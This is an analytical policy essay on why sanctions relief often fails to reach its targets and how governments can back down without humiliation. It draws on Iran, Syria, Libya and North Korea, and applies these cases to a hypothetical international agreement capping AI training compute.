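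By the early 1990s Russians could leave freely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties*, Russia received ordinary tariff rates under presidential waivers from June 1992, and from September 1994 because it was found in full compliance with the Jackson-Vanik amendment. But the amendment still covered Russia, and only Congress could change that. The White House kept reviewing Russian emigration twice a year until 2012.

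Congress released other former Soviet states from the Jackson-Vanik amendment one at a time, including Georgia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2006. The Heritage Foundation's *After WTO Membership* notes that the United States stopped classifying Russia as a nonmarket economy in 2002, and that Russia's chief rabbi had asked President George W. Bush to repeal the amendment. But members of Congress had other disputes with Moscow and little reason to give up a source of leverage. In 2002, a Russian ban on American poultry helped stall one attempt at repeal.

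Congress finally repealed the Jackson-Vanik amendment when Americans stood to lose from delay. Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, and its members must give one another permanent normal trade relations. The repeal bill removed a penalty for conduct Russia had already abandoned, but it also contained the Magnitsky Act, which imposed sanctions on Russians implicated in human rights abuses. *Jackson-Vanik amendment repealed; Magnitsky provisions draw Russian ire* (Crook, 2013) reports that Russia responded by ending agreements with the United States on adoption and crime.

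Because of the waivers, Russia lost little trade while the Jackson-Vanik amendment remained in force. The Moscow Times (2012) called the amendment's impact more symbolic than practical. The case is therefore good evidence that a sanctions law can survive for 18 years after the target complies, but poor evidence that this does much economic harm. The harm can be much greater when the surviving law blocks payments.

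A government can also impose the same restriction on several grounds. Libnanews' *Sanctions against Iran* explains that American law may list a company under several authorities, so removing one listing doesn't necessarily free it. In 2019 the Trump administration imposed terrorism sanctions on Iran's central bank, which was already under other sanctions. Any later president who wanted to lift the bank's nuclear penalties would also have to defend lifting a terrorism penalty.

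### Why banks turn down lawful business

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to moving billions of dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollar payments for a year. The United States could punish a French bank because dollar payments usually pass through banks in New York.

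BNP Paribas had broken American law, but its punishment also made other banks wary of legal business. Banks and firms overcomply when they refuse business that sanctions law allows because they fear penalties. Suppose a bank could earn $1 million a year from an Iranian client that appears lawful. Its lawyers think there is a one in 5,000 chance that the client has a hidden owner on a sanctions list, which would expose the bank to a $9 billion fine. The expected fine is $1.8 million, so the bank declines the business even though it is almost certainly legal.

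A government can make this problem worse without meaning to, because after each big fine, banks take its threats more seriously and are less likely to act on its later permission to do business.

### What Iran did, and which sanctions remained

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. By 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that it had done what the deal required first, Iran had:

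- cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100;
- shipped roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia;
- removed the core of its Arak reactor and filled it with concrete;
- admitted inspectors to monitor its nuclear sites continuously.

The same day, the EU ended its oil embargo, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iranian banks. Iran regained access to money frozen abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of it.

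Other American sanctions stayed, because they punished Iran for supporting terrorism, testing missiles and abusing human rights. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, and Iranian payments could not pass through American banks, which ruled out most business in dollars. Foreign firms still risked penalties if they dealt with about 200 listed Iranians or with the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large and often hidden holdings across the economy.

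Pauly recommends "disentangling demands", so that a target conceding on one issue avoids at least some of the punishment. The Obama administration did this with Iran, but this approach works poorly for payments. A European company selling pumps to Iran needs every bank that handles the payment to accept it, and a single remaining sanction on anyone involved may stop the sale.

The president had also suspended the relevant laws without repealing them, and had to renew the waivers every 120 or 180 days. One of those laws, the Iran Sanctions Act, was due to expire at the end of 2016. The Senate voted 99 to 0 to extend it for ten years.

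### Encouragement did not persuade the banks

In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank said Iran had received "almost nothing" from the nuclear deal. The next month John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met European bankers in London to encourage them to do legitimate business with Iran. The same day Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and formerly the Treasury's top sanctions official, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing so. He found it odd that the US government was urging foreign banks to do business that it barred American banks from doing.

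A government licence may not be enough to deliver sanctions relief, because banks can refuse to process the transaction. Iran had $5.7 billion in Omani currency at a bank in Oman and wanted to convert it into euros, which required first converting it into dollars. The US Treasury licensed the conversion in February 2016, but a Senate investigation later found that two American banks had refused officials' requests to carry it out. The US government also had trouble paying Iran. When it settled an old debt to Iran in January 2016, it flew in foreign banknotes, and President Barack Obama explained that the two countries had no banking relationship.

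Besides overcompliance, the condition of Iranian banks was a reason for caution. They had spent years outside the international financial system and had weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards for such controls, suspended its countermeasures against Iran in June 2016 but kept the country on its blacklist.

Oil buyers came back anyway. These figures from OPEC, the European Commission and the UN's trade and development agency show how much changed, and how quickly it changed back:

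| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's crude oil exports (million barrels a day) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| EU trade with Iran, both directions (€ billion) | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| Foreign direct investment in Iran ($ billion) | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Iran's oil exports almost doubled in two years, and most of the growth in its trade with Europe came from Europe buying Iranian oil. But Iran got only about a tenth to a sixth of the $30 billion to $50 billion a year in foreign investment that its president, Hassan Rouhani, had hoped for.

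Investors have more to lose than oil buyers if sanctions return, which helps explain why oil recovered and investment didn't. A refinery that buys one tanker of crude risks one payment. Suppose a gas field costs 100 to develop and returns 30 a year for ten years, but pays nothing from the year in which sanctions return. If they never return, the investor makes a profit of 200. If the chance of their return is 10 per cent a year, expected income is about 176 and the project still makes sense. At 25 per cent a year, expected income is about 85, less than the cost, so the investor stays away even though the project is legal and would probably run for at least two years.

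### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He argued that the deal was too weak and did nothing about Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

Investors who had trusted the deal lost business or money. The French energy company Total had agreed in 2017 to develop part of a huge offshore gas field. It said it would leave unless Washington gave it a specific exemption, because American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. It had spent less than €40 million by then, which suggests it had been careful from the start. Iran Air had ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and received three.

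European governments opposed the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal but could not replace what Iran lost. The EU forbade its companies to obey the restored American sanctions, but this had little effect on companies that needed American banks more than Iranian customers. The European Commission suggested that the European Investment Bank lend to Iran, but the bank's president objected that this would endanger its funding. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to arrange trade without dollar payments. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

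Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026.

### How snapback works

The 2015 agreement also contained a rule for restoring UN sanctions, which its supporters called snapback. The UN Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto from its five permanent members to impose sanctions. If Iran had cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that the Council would vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

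The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* sets out the procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day period begins.
3. The Council can adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
4. If it doesn't, the earlier UN sanctions return automatically.

Under the snapback procedure in the Iran nuclear deal, UN sanctions return unless the Security Council passes a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution, so no other member can protect Iran with a veto. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council said it had no right to do so after leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, before the right to use it was due to expire that October.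 The Council failed to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Snapback reassured the coercers because a government that can restore sanctions in a month takes less risk by lifting them earlier, and can more easily defend the deal against critics at home who expect the target to cheat. Without it, the coercers might have insisted on keeping UN sanctions for years while they checked Iran's behaviour.

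But the rule also made the relief worth less to Iran. In the gas-field example, the investor gives up when the yearly risk of sanctions returning reaches a little over 20 per cent, and anything that makes their return easier raises that risk. Snapback was also one-sided, because Iran had no procedure to bring back its uranium or its reactor core in 30 days and could respond to a breach only by breaking its own promises. The agreement did protect investors in one way, by exempting existing contracts from the returning UN sanctions.

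It's hard to tell how much business the UN snapback procedure deterred. European companies mostly feared American law, and the United States restored its own sanctions in 2018 without using that procedure. So most of the risk probably came from a president's freedom to stop signing sanctions waivers, which no UN rule could have limited.

### Iran at the end of 2026

A year after the UN sanctions returned, governments still disagreed about whether they were in force. Russia and China maintain that nobody validly triggered snapback, the mechanism for restoring the sanctions. Russia argues that Britain, France, Germany and the United States had lost the right to use it by breaking the deal. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* reported that the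 Council had never approved the panel's members. By October, the United States was seeking a new monitoring body, according to Massoud (2026), *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

Snapback also made sanctions relief legally harder to deliver under any new deal. The sanctions returned without needing a vote in favour, but removing them takes a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to stop their war and negotiate for 60 days. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that experts doubted whether the promised relief could reach Iran without the divided Council's approval.

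The memorandum included immediate relief from American sanctions. Price, Lee and colleagues (2026) judged in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* that it seemed to give Iran several benefits up front and extract little in return. On 21 June the Treasury issued a licence that allowed anyone to buy Iranian oil for 60 days. The licence had to waive nearly a dozen sets of sanctions, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*.

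The US licence for Iranian oil sales lasted 16 days. The Treasury revoked it on 7 July after the Revolutionary Guards attacked three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Buyers had until 17 July to finish deals already under way, but the money had to go into a blocked account. In CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*, an American official described the memorandum as "entirely performance-based". Iran's deputy foreign minister called the revocation a breach.

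The United States then restored a naval blockade in July and began a new sanctions campaign in August, and Iran exported no crude oil in September. The National's *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy* (2026) reported on 2 December that the International Monetary Fund expected Iran's economy to shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026. The same article quoted the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, which doubted that the hardship would force concessions because Iran had learned over decades of sanctions to trade by other routes.

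Negotiators were still discussing relief in November. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed a report by the Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya that the United States might unfreeze $6 billion to $9 billion in return for limits on enrichment. Neither government has confirmed those terms, and Sputnik is owned by the Russian state.

### What reached Syria

In Syria's case, the United States removed the sanctions laws themselves. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and Trump announced in May 2025 that he would lift American sanctions. An executive order ended the main programme that June. In December 2025 Congress repealed the Caesar Act, a 2019 law that threatened foreign companies with sanctions if they helped Syria's government to rebuild. In August 2026 the State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which had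 included the country since 1979.

The US State, Treasury and Commerce departments reassured companies in joint guidance that sanctions generally no longer blocked most business with Syria, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Eases Restrictions On Commercial Engagement With Syria*. Companies must still avoid people on sanctions lists, including Assad's associates, drug traffickers and members of al-Qaeda, so banks have to check who owns their Syrian clients.

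The order of these steps mattered. More than a year passed between the executive order and Syria's removal from the terrorism list. The Week's *Rebuilding bridges* reported an Israeli commentator's view that the listing kept Syria cut off from international banking in the meantime and made large-scale reconstruction impossible. As with Iran, one remaining sanction preserved much of the effect of those that had been lifted.

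Some money and services have reached Syria. President Ahmed al-Sharaa made the country's first international Visa payment in August 2026, and the Qatari bank QNB and Mastercard have issued the first Syrian card that foreign businesses accept. The Dubai ports company DP World has begun to act on its promise to invest $800 million in the port of Tartus. But the World Bank estimates that rebuilding will cost $216 billion, and the government spent about $1 billion more than it collected in the first half of 2026, according to The National's *Syria 'pressing on accelerator' to attract US investors* (2026).

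Al-Sharaa said in September that Syria's economy had grown from about $20 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to the Bulgarian article *САЩ вдигнаха тежките санкции срещу Сирия*. That 60 per cent rise should not be credited to sanctions relief, because the figures are his own, the civil war had largely ended, and a stronger currency makes an economy look larger in dollars. The World Bank had forecast real growth of about 1 per cent for 2025.

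Banks are still the weak point in Syria's sanctions relief. In September Syria was still trying to restore correspondent links, the accounts banks hold with one another to make foreign payments, according to the state news agency (Hammoud 2026, *Syria seeks correspondent banking links as seven delegations eye new banks*). Two months later, *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector* (Domat 2026) described an economy that still ran on cash. Fear of penalties may explain part of this, but Syrian banks also came out of the war poor and out of practice.

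Syria is an unusually favourable case, because the government that Washington had been punishing no longer existed and American officials wanted the new one to succeed. A state that limited its AI programme would probably still have the same leaders, and the states that had sanctioned it would be more reluctant to repeal their sanctions laws.

### Designing relief that arrives

An AI agreement that used sanctions would need relief that doesn't depend entirely on the goodwill of later politicians or banks' willingness to take risks. Money is the simplest form of relief to deliver early. Under an interim nuclear deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in instalments over six months, some of them tied to steps such as diluting its most highly enriched uranium. Each payment was small enough for the states imposing sanctions to risk, and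 the United States couldn't easily take the money back once Iran had it. An AI agreement could likewise pay a state in stages as it shut down training runs above a compute cap. Staged payment is less useful for a concession that can't be divided into steps.

Governments could also write sanctions laws to expire unless legislators vote to renew them. This would have helped Russia, whose supporters in Congress had to assemble a majority to remove the Jackson-Vanik amendment, but not Iran in 2016, when almost every senator wanted to renew the sanctions. A stronger rule would end sanctions automatically once inspectors had certified compliance for a set number of years, although a legislature could still reimpose them by passing a new law.

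When sanctions relief depends on trade, how long a licence lasts and how hard it is to revoke matter more than how much it covers. The 60-day oil licence of June 2026 was very broad, but the Treasury could revoke it at any time, so it was useful mainly for cargoes that were ready to sail. A five-year licence that protected contracts signed before a dispute would let companies complete them, but the sanctioning state would lose some of its ability to punish cheating quickly. A compromise might allow the state to stop new contracts at once but let existing ones run for two years. Licences to buy chips would raise the same problem.

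Written assurances to banks are easy to give and probably worthwhile, but they have a modest record. Kerry's encouragement was oral, but American banks also refused to use the Omani licence, which was written and specific. Letters promising particular banks that they won't be penalised for a named transaction if they carry out specified checks would address the fear more directly than general guidance, though bankers will also ask whether the next administration would honour them. It may be more reliable to name one or two banks in the agreement and exempt them by law, so that payments have at least one route.

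The remaining option is compensation for early withdrawal. In the talks of 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave a restored deal, and American officials replied that no president could bind the next one. A deposit would not require binding a future president. The coercers would place money with a third party, which would repay investors any investment they had not yet recovered if sanctions returned while inspectors were certifying compliance. In the gas-field example, with a 25 per cent yearly risk, the fund could expect to pay out about 45 for every 100 invested. Adding the expected income of 85 makes the project worth 130, so the investor goes ahead. If the yearly risk fell to 10 per cent, the expected payout would fall to about 20, so coercers that kept their word would get most of their deposit back.

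A compensation fund would still need someone to decide who broke the agreement. In July 2026, Washington said Iran's attack on the tankers had broken their agreement, while Tehran said the revoked licence had. If a dispute like this froze the fund for years, investors would ignore the fund when deciding whether to build.

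## How can a government give way without humiliation?

A leader may turn down a deal that would leave his country better off, because he personally bears some of the costs of giving way. Voters or colleagues may remove him for obeying a foreign power. Other governments may respect him less and ask for more next time.

The earlier model can include this as one more cost of complying, F, for loss of face. The target complies only if:

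(t − s)P + R > V + F

In the compute-cap example, the pressure on the state was 60 and the training runs it had to cancel were worth 40, so it complied. If its leader also counts humiliation as a loss of 25, he refuses, even though complying would leave the country 20 better off. The coercing governments could pay him to accept, but it may be cheaper to make his retreat less embarrassing. An off-ramp does this by keeping the political damage of backing down to a level the government can bear.

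Compellence tends to be humiliating because the target has to give way in full view, as Borghard (2021) points out in *Assumption #2*. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports that Chinese officials often stress that popular nationalism limits what they can concede, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling public opinion. The officials may be right, but the claim also helps them in negotiations.

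A laboratory experiment gives some support to the fear that giving way invites further demands. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter had people play games for money in which a player could resist a series of challengers. Players generally built reputations and benefited from doing so, although some ignored the incentive.

### Limiting the demand

The political scientist Alexander George, who first published on coercive diplomacy in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971, with David Hall and William Simons), argued that how hard a target resists depends partly on what the coercer demands. It is easiest to get an opponent to stop short of its goal, harder to make it undo what it has done, and hardest to make it change its government. George credited Kennedy with demanding only that the missiles leave Cuba, without also demanding Castro's removal. He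 also advised governments in a crisis to leave the opponent a way out that is compatible with its basic interests.

Libya illustrates Pauly's point. In his account, Libya defied the United States between 1986 and 1998 because it correctly believed that the Americans wanted Qaddafi gone. The United States later stopped demanding his removal but still threatened to overthrow him if he refused its narrower demands, and bargaining over his weapons became possible.

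If a state exceeds a compute cap, a limited demand would be that it end the training run that broke the rule. Ordering it to dismantle its leading AI company would also require it to accept a public defeat.

### Ways to soften a concession

If a coercer makes its demand in private, a government can give way without many people knowing. In 1903 a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and a Briton met to settle the border between Alaska and Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that if the panel failed, he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself. The British member, Lord Alverstone, voted with the Americans, and London could present the result as a legal ruling, though Canadians were still furious.

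Matching concessions let each leader point to what the other gave up. By April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. The political scientist Kai He wrote in *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war* that both countries had reasons to negotiate, but neither wanted to move first and look as if it had given in. In May their negotiators met in Geneva and announced that each side would cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. Trump said this and later talks had produced a deal that benefited America, while *China Is Winning Trump's Trade War* (Liu, 2025) reported that China believed it was winning.

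A government may also find it easier to yield to a third party than to its opponent. In 1977 an arbitration court awarded Chile three islands near the tip of South America that Argentina also claimed. Argentina rejected the ruling and came within hours of invading in December 1978, then called off the attack and accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II. The 1984 treaty left the islands with Chile but limited Chile's claims to the surrounding sea. In an Argentine referendum, about 80 per cent of voters approved it.

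Some governments present a concession as their own decision. In December 2003 Qaddafi told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington. American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein days earlier, and Qaddafi expected people to compare Libya with Iraq. His foreign minister therefore announced that Libya had decided "with its own free will" to give up its banned weapons, and Qaddafi endorsed the announcement in a single written sentence. William Burns, who had negotiated with Libya for the United States, later said of Qaddafi, "He needed a way out, and we gave him a tough but defensible one."

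Delay makes the link between a threat and a concession less obvious. In August 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on two Turkish ministers and raised tariffs on Turkish metals, largely because Turkey was holding Andrew Brunson, an American pastor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan refused to give in. In October a Turkish court convicted Brunson of aiding terrorism but released him for time served, and Erdoğan said the judges had decided independently. Washington lifted the sanctions on the ministers three weeks later.

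### When do private threats work?

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both the coercing leader and the target's leader face domestic audiences. A public threat makes it harder for the coercer to back down, but also harder for the target to give in. A private threat is less believable because the coercer's voters never hear it, but the target's leader can yield to it without political damage at home. Kurizaki concludes that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one, and illustrates this with the Alaska dispute.

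As an invented example, suppose that P is 100, V is 40, s is 0.1 and there is no reward. A public threat might raise t to 0.9 and produce a pressure of 80. But if F, the leader's loss from giving way, is 50 when he does so in public, he will resist any pressure below 90. A private threat with t at 0.6 produces a pressure of only 50, but that is enough if F is close to zero.

Coercers can also make private threats believable in other ways. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) summarises Anne Sartori's argument that states want to keep a reputation as honest bargainers. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) adds that a threat can damage relations on matters unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the dispute has reason not to risk this for a bluff, so even a private threat gives some information about the coercer's intentions. This should apply well to the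 United States and China, which have much other business to lose, but less well to a coercer that has already cut most of its ties with the target.

Secrecy can also last too long. An event report from Tufts University warns that the public may feel blindsided by a deal's terms and ratification may then falter.

### Which excuses does the public accept?

In the American survey described earlier, a president who dropped a threat recovered his approval by citing new information. Researchers in East Asia have tested other justifications.

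*To war or not to war*, by Nguyen Cao, reports an online experiment run in December 2021 with 1,905 Japanese voters. Everyone read that China had occupied one of the disputed Senkaku Islands, and that the Japanese government had taken a tough stance and then backed down. One group read no explanation, and five other groups each read a different one.

| Government's explanation | Change in approval (percentage points) | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
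|---|---|---|
| None (21% approved) | – | −0.52 |
| It will take China to an international court | +21 | 0.08 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | +17 | −0.07 |
| China is threatening war | +15 | −0.17 |
| It is asking the United Nations to mediate | +14 | −0.14 |
| China is threatening economic sanctions | +1 (not significant) | −0.45 |

Going to court doubled approval, but most respondents still did not approve. A court case is also hardly a concession, since Japan would still be pursuing the dispute. Nguyen Cao thinks the result reflects a strong belief among the Japanese that the law is on their side. The same excuse might win less approval for a government that expected to lose its case.

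What the government gave up may matter more than how it explained itself. Shoko Kohama, Kai Quek and Atsushi Tago had run a similar experiment in Japan, in which Chinese drones flew over the islands but Japan lost no territory. About 45 per cent of their respondents approved when the government backed down without explanation, compared with 21 per cent of Nguyen Cao's. The surveys differed in other ways too, but the 24-point gap is larger than the gain from any of the excuses. This fits George's advice to limit the demand.

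*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Respondents approved more of a leader who made concessions if he turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted UN mediation. They approved less of a leader who backed down in the face of American military threats than of one who gave no reason, especially if they were nationalists or hawks.

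In surveys, Japanese respondents sympathised with a government that wanted to avoid a war, while Chinese respondents disapproved of a leader who yielded to American threats. Yielding may have seemed more humiliating in the Chinese survey because the threat came from an outside power, and Japan also has a strong pacifist tradition. Washington should therefore not assume that a loud threat gives a Chinese leader an excuse to stop a training run. UN mediation raised approval in both countries, so of these excuses, yielding to a third party has the broadest support. Neither survey tested a delay.

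The coercer can also help. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) found experimentally that a state can reduce the public disapproval its opponent's leader faces for backing down by reassuring the opponent, appealing to shared norms or making a counterthreat. The finding on counterthreats is hard to reconcile with the Chinese reaction to American threats, so a coercer would be wiser to rely on reassurance and shared norms.

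In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Koo and Quek report an experiment, run during the US-China trade war, in which the Chinese government could reduce the damage from a concession by presenting it as a win. The United States could undo this effect by also presenting the outcome as a win, even if it was the one backing down.

According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kohama, Quek and Tago found that the strategies that protected a leader at home generally did not reduce the damage to his reputation in the rival country. A leader who keeps his job by giving a good excuse may therefore still face a second demand.

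### Does an easy exit weaken the threat?

Critics of off-ramps can argue that preparing one makes a coercer look reluctant to carry out its threat, and that a target that can back down painlessly will keep testing the limits.

Some evidence suggests that governments look less determined when they use quiet diplomacy. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, both public and private threats made a country seem more likely to stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of 799 international affairs experts by Chubb (2024), the American experts were most confident that China would back down while a crisis stayed private. Many raised their estimate of China's resolve after reading about Chinese public opinion.

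The first half of the criticism is wrong because F is on the other side of the inequality from t and P. F is a loss from complying, so lowering it does not change t or P. A coercer can move its bombers into position and offer a private way out on the same day.

Off-ramps are harder to defend when a state has not yet broken the rules, because they can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose that secretly exceeding a cap is worth 20 to a state, and that inspectors catch half of all violators, who then stop and gain nothing. The expected gain from cheating is 10. If getting caught also brings a humiliation equal to a loss of 25, the expected loss is 12.5, so the state does better by complying. If an off-ramp cuts the humiliation to 5, the expected loss falls to 2.5, and the state does better by cheating.

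Humiliation is a poor penalty because it falls on the leader who gives way and spares the one who holds out. A better penalty would be the loss of chips that the state had deposited in a third country. The state would lose them whether or not it ended the forbidden run, so the penalty would discourage cheating without making it harder to stop. The agreement could also offer the off-ramp only once and increase the penalty for later offences.

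### Exits from a broken compute cap

Suppose inspectors suspect that a government, or a company on its territory, has used undeclared chips to train a model above the cap. An amnesty would give every party a fixed period, perhaps six months, to declare hidden chips without penalty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members a similar opportunity. India said in a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons, but after the convention took effect in 1997, it declared about 1,000 tonnes of them and later destroyed them under inspection. South Korea also declared a stockpile, and the inspectorate's published reports referred to the country only as "a State Party".

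A chip amnesty could keep the public from learning who had declared chips, if everyone filed at the same time and the inspectors published only totals. Inspectors would still learn how many chips there were and where, and a government might fear that an enemy would obtain this information and use it to choose targets. A company might surrender its chips but keep a model it had trained on them, so the declaration would have to cover past use as well as hardware. Companies would also need a promise that nobody would prosecute them for what they declared.

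States tend to confess as little as they can. Pauly found that Iraq in the 1990s admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew, and that South Africa planned to hide its past weapons work from the IAEA even as it dismantled the weapons.

Britain and the United States got Libya to reveal more of its nuclear programme by privately showing it some of their evidence. In October 2003 they seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who did not know about the secret talks with Qaddafi, planned a press conference. The CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him, and two intelligence officers took the evidence to Tripoli instead. Libya let in a secret technical team within two weeks, but it still hid much of its nuclear programme. In November the Americans produced a recording of a Libyan official talking to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who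 ran a black market in nuclear technology, and the next month Libya handed over its warhead designs.

Inspectors could show a government a satellite image of one undeclared data centre shortly before the amnesty ended, and let it wonder what else they had found.

Converting a facility to another use would let its owner keep the building, the staff and most of the income. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and turned it into a research centre that kept about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's government could say that it had not closed the site. Iran resumed enrichment there in November 2019, after the United States left the deal.

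A data centre converted from training models to running them for customers would be easier to convert back, because many of the same chips can do both. Removing the fast connections that let thousands of chips work together would make this slower, and inspectors could check that they had not been put back. Inspectors would see the site and its new work, but the public might hear only that a company needed more capacity for its customers. Inspectors would not know what had happened to the forbidden model unless the agreement also required the owner to delete it or store it under supervision.

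A pause announced by both sides would best conceal that one of them had given way. If Washington and Beijing said on the same day that each would suspend its largest training runs for 90 days, the public would not learn that either had exceeded the cap. Inspectors would still need to confirm in private that the violator had stopped.

The compliant country would have to halt its own work because its rival broke the agreement. Its leader would be tempted to tell voters that he had forced the other side to stop, which, if Koo and Quek are right, could make it harder for the other leader to keep the bargain. Before Libya's announcement in 2003, Libya, the United States and Britain negotiated its wording, and Bush and Blair agreed to welcome it. A joint pause would need similar preparation. It would also need to survive leaks, since companies that had stopped work because of someone else's violation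 would have a good reason to leak.

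## Does rewarding restraint invite extortion?

Critics of rewards argue that paying one country to stop a dangerous programme shows other countries that they could be paid to give one up too. Similarly, if a landlord takes £50 off the rent of any tenant who gives up a dog, tenants without dogs have a reason to get one. Critics also object that countries that never had a programme get nothing, while the country that was paid can keep part of its programme and ask for more money to give it up later.

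Suppose a weapons programme costs 30 to start and is worth 20 to the state that owns it. The state doesn't start it, because it would lose 10. Then it sees other governments pay 50 to states that stop their programmes, and it estimates a one-half chance of getting the same deal. The programme is now worth starting, because it has an even chance of bringing in 50 or remaining worth 20, for an expected value of 35. If the state also expected to lose more than 5 from sanctions or an attack, it would not start the programme, so the extortion objection is strongest against payers who have stopped making threats.

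In 2003, after North Korea had broken one such deal, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *A Nuclear Dilemma* argued that "sweetening the pot" to bring the country back into the NPT would only lead to more violations.

### The 1994 deal with North Korea

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision a day before it took legal effect. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant that could extract plutonium, a bomb material, from the reactor's used fuel. After 18 months of crisis, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop making plutonium, and in return an international consortium, KEDO, would supply fuel oil and build two modern reactors that were less useful for making bombs. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out what became of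 the promises:

| Promise | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the Yongbyon reactor and plutonium plant, and stop building two larger reactors | North Korea | It kept the freeze until December 2002 |
| Seal up the used fuel and later let it leave the country | North Korea | Workers finished sealing it in 2000, but it never left |
| Admit full inspections once much of the first new reactor was built | North Korea | Construction never got that far |
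| Work towards a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons | Both | North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment |
| Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | United States | KEDO supplied it, with some delays, until late 2002 |
| Arrange two new reactors, the first by 2003 | United States | KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
| Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | United States | It disclaimed "hostile intent" in 2000, then sent mixed signals |
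| Move towards normal relations | Both | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000, but the two never exchanged ambassadors |

In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over its enrichment programme, which offered a second route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, but North Korea then denied this. KEDO stopped the oil shipments from December. Within weeks North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors and left the NPT. KEDO suspended work on the reactors a year later and abandoned them in 2006.

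### Extortion or broken promises?

"The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't," President George W. Bush said in March 2003, in remarks reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. North Korea did have an enrichment programme. In November 2010 it showed a large centrifuge plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

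The political scientist Tristan Volpe also describes North Korea's behaviour as blackmail. In his doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) argued that the regime had lost Soviet aid at the end of the Cold War and needed foreign supplies, especially energy, to keep its military and political elite loyal. The 1994 deal provided some of these supplies and made an attack on Yongbyon less likely, while North Korea kept working on missiles and enrichment. A few years later it used similar tactics to try to sell its missile programme, but the United States did not buy it.

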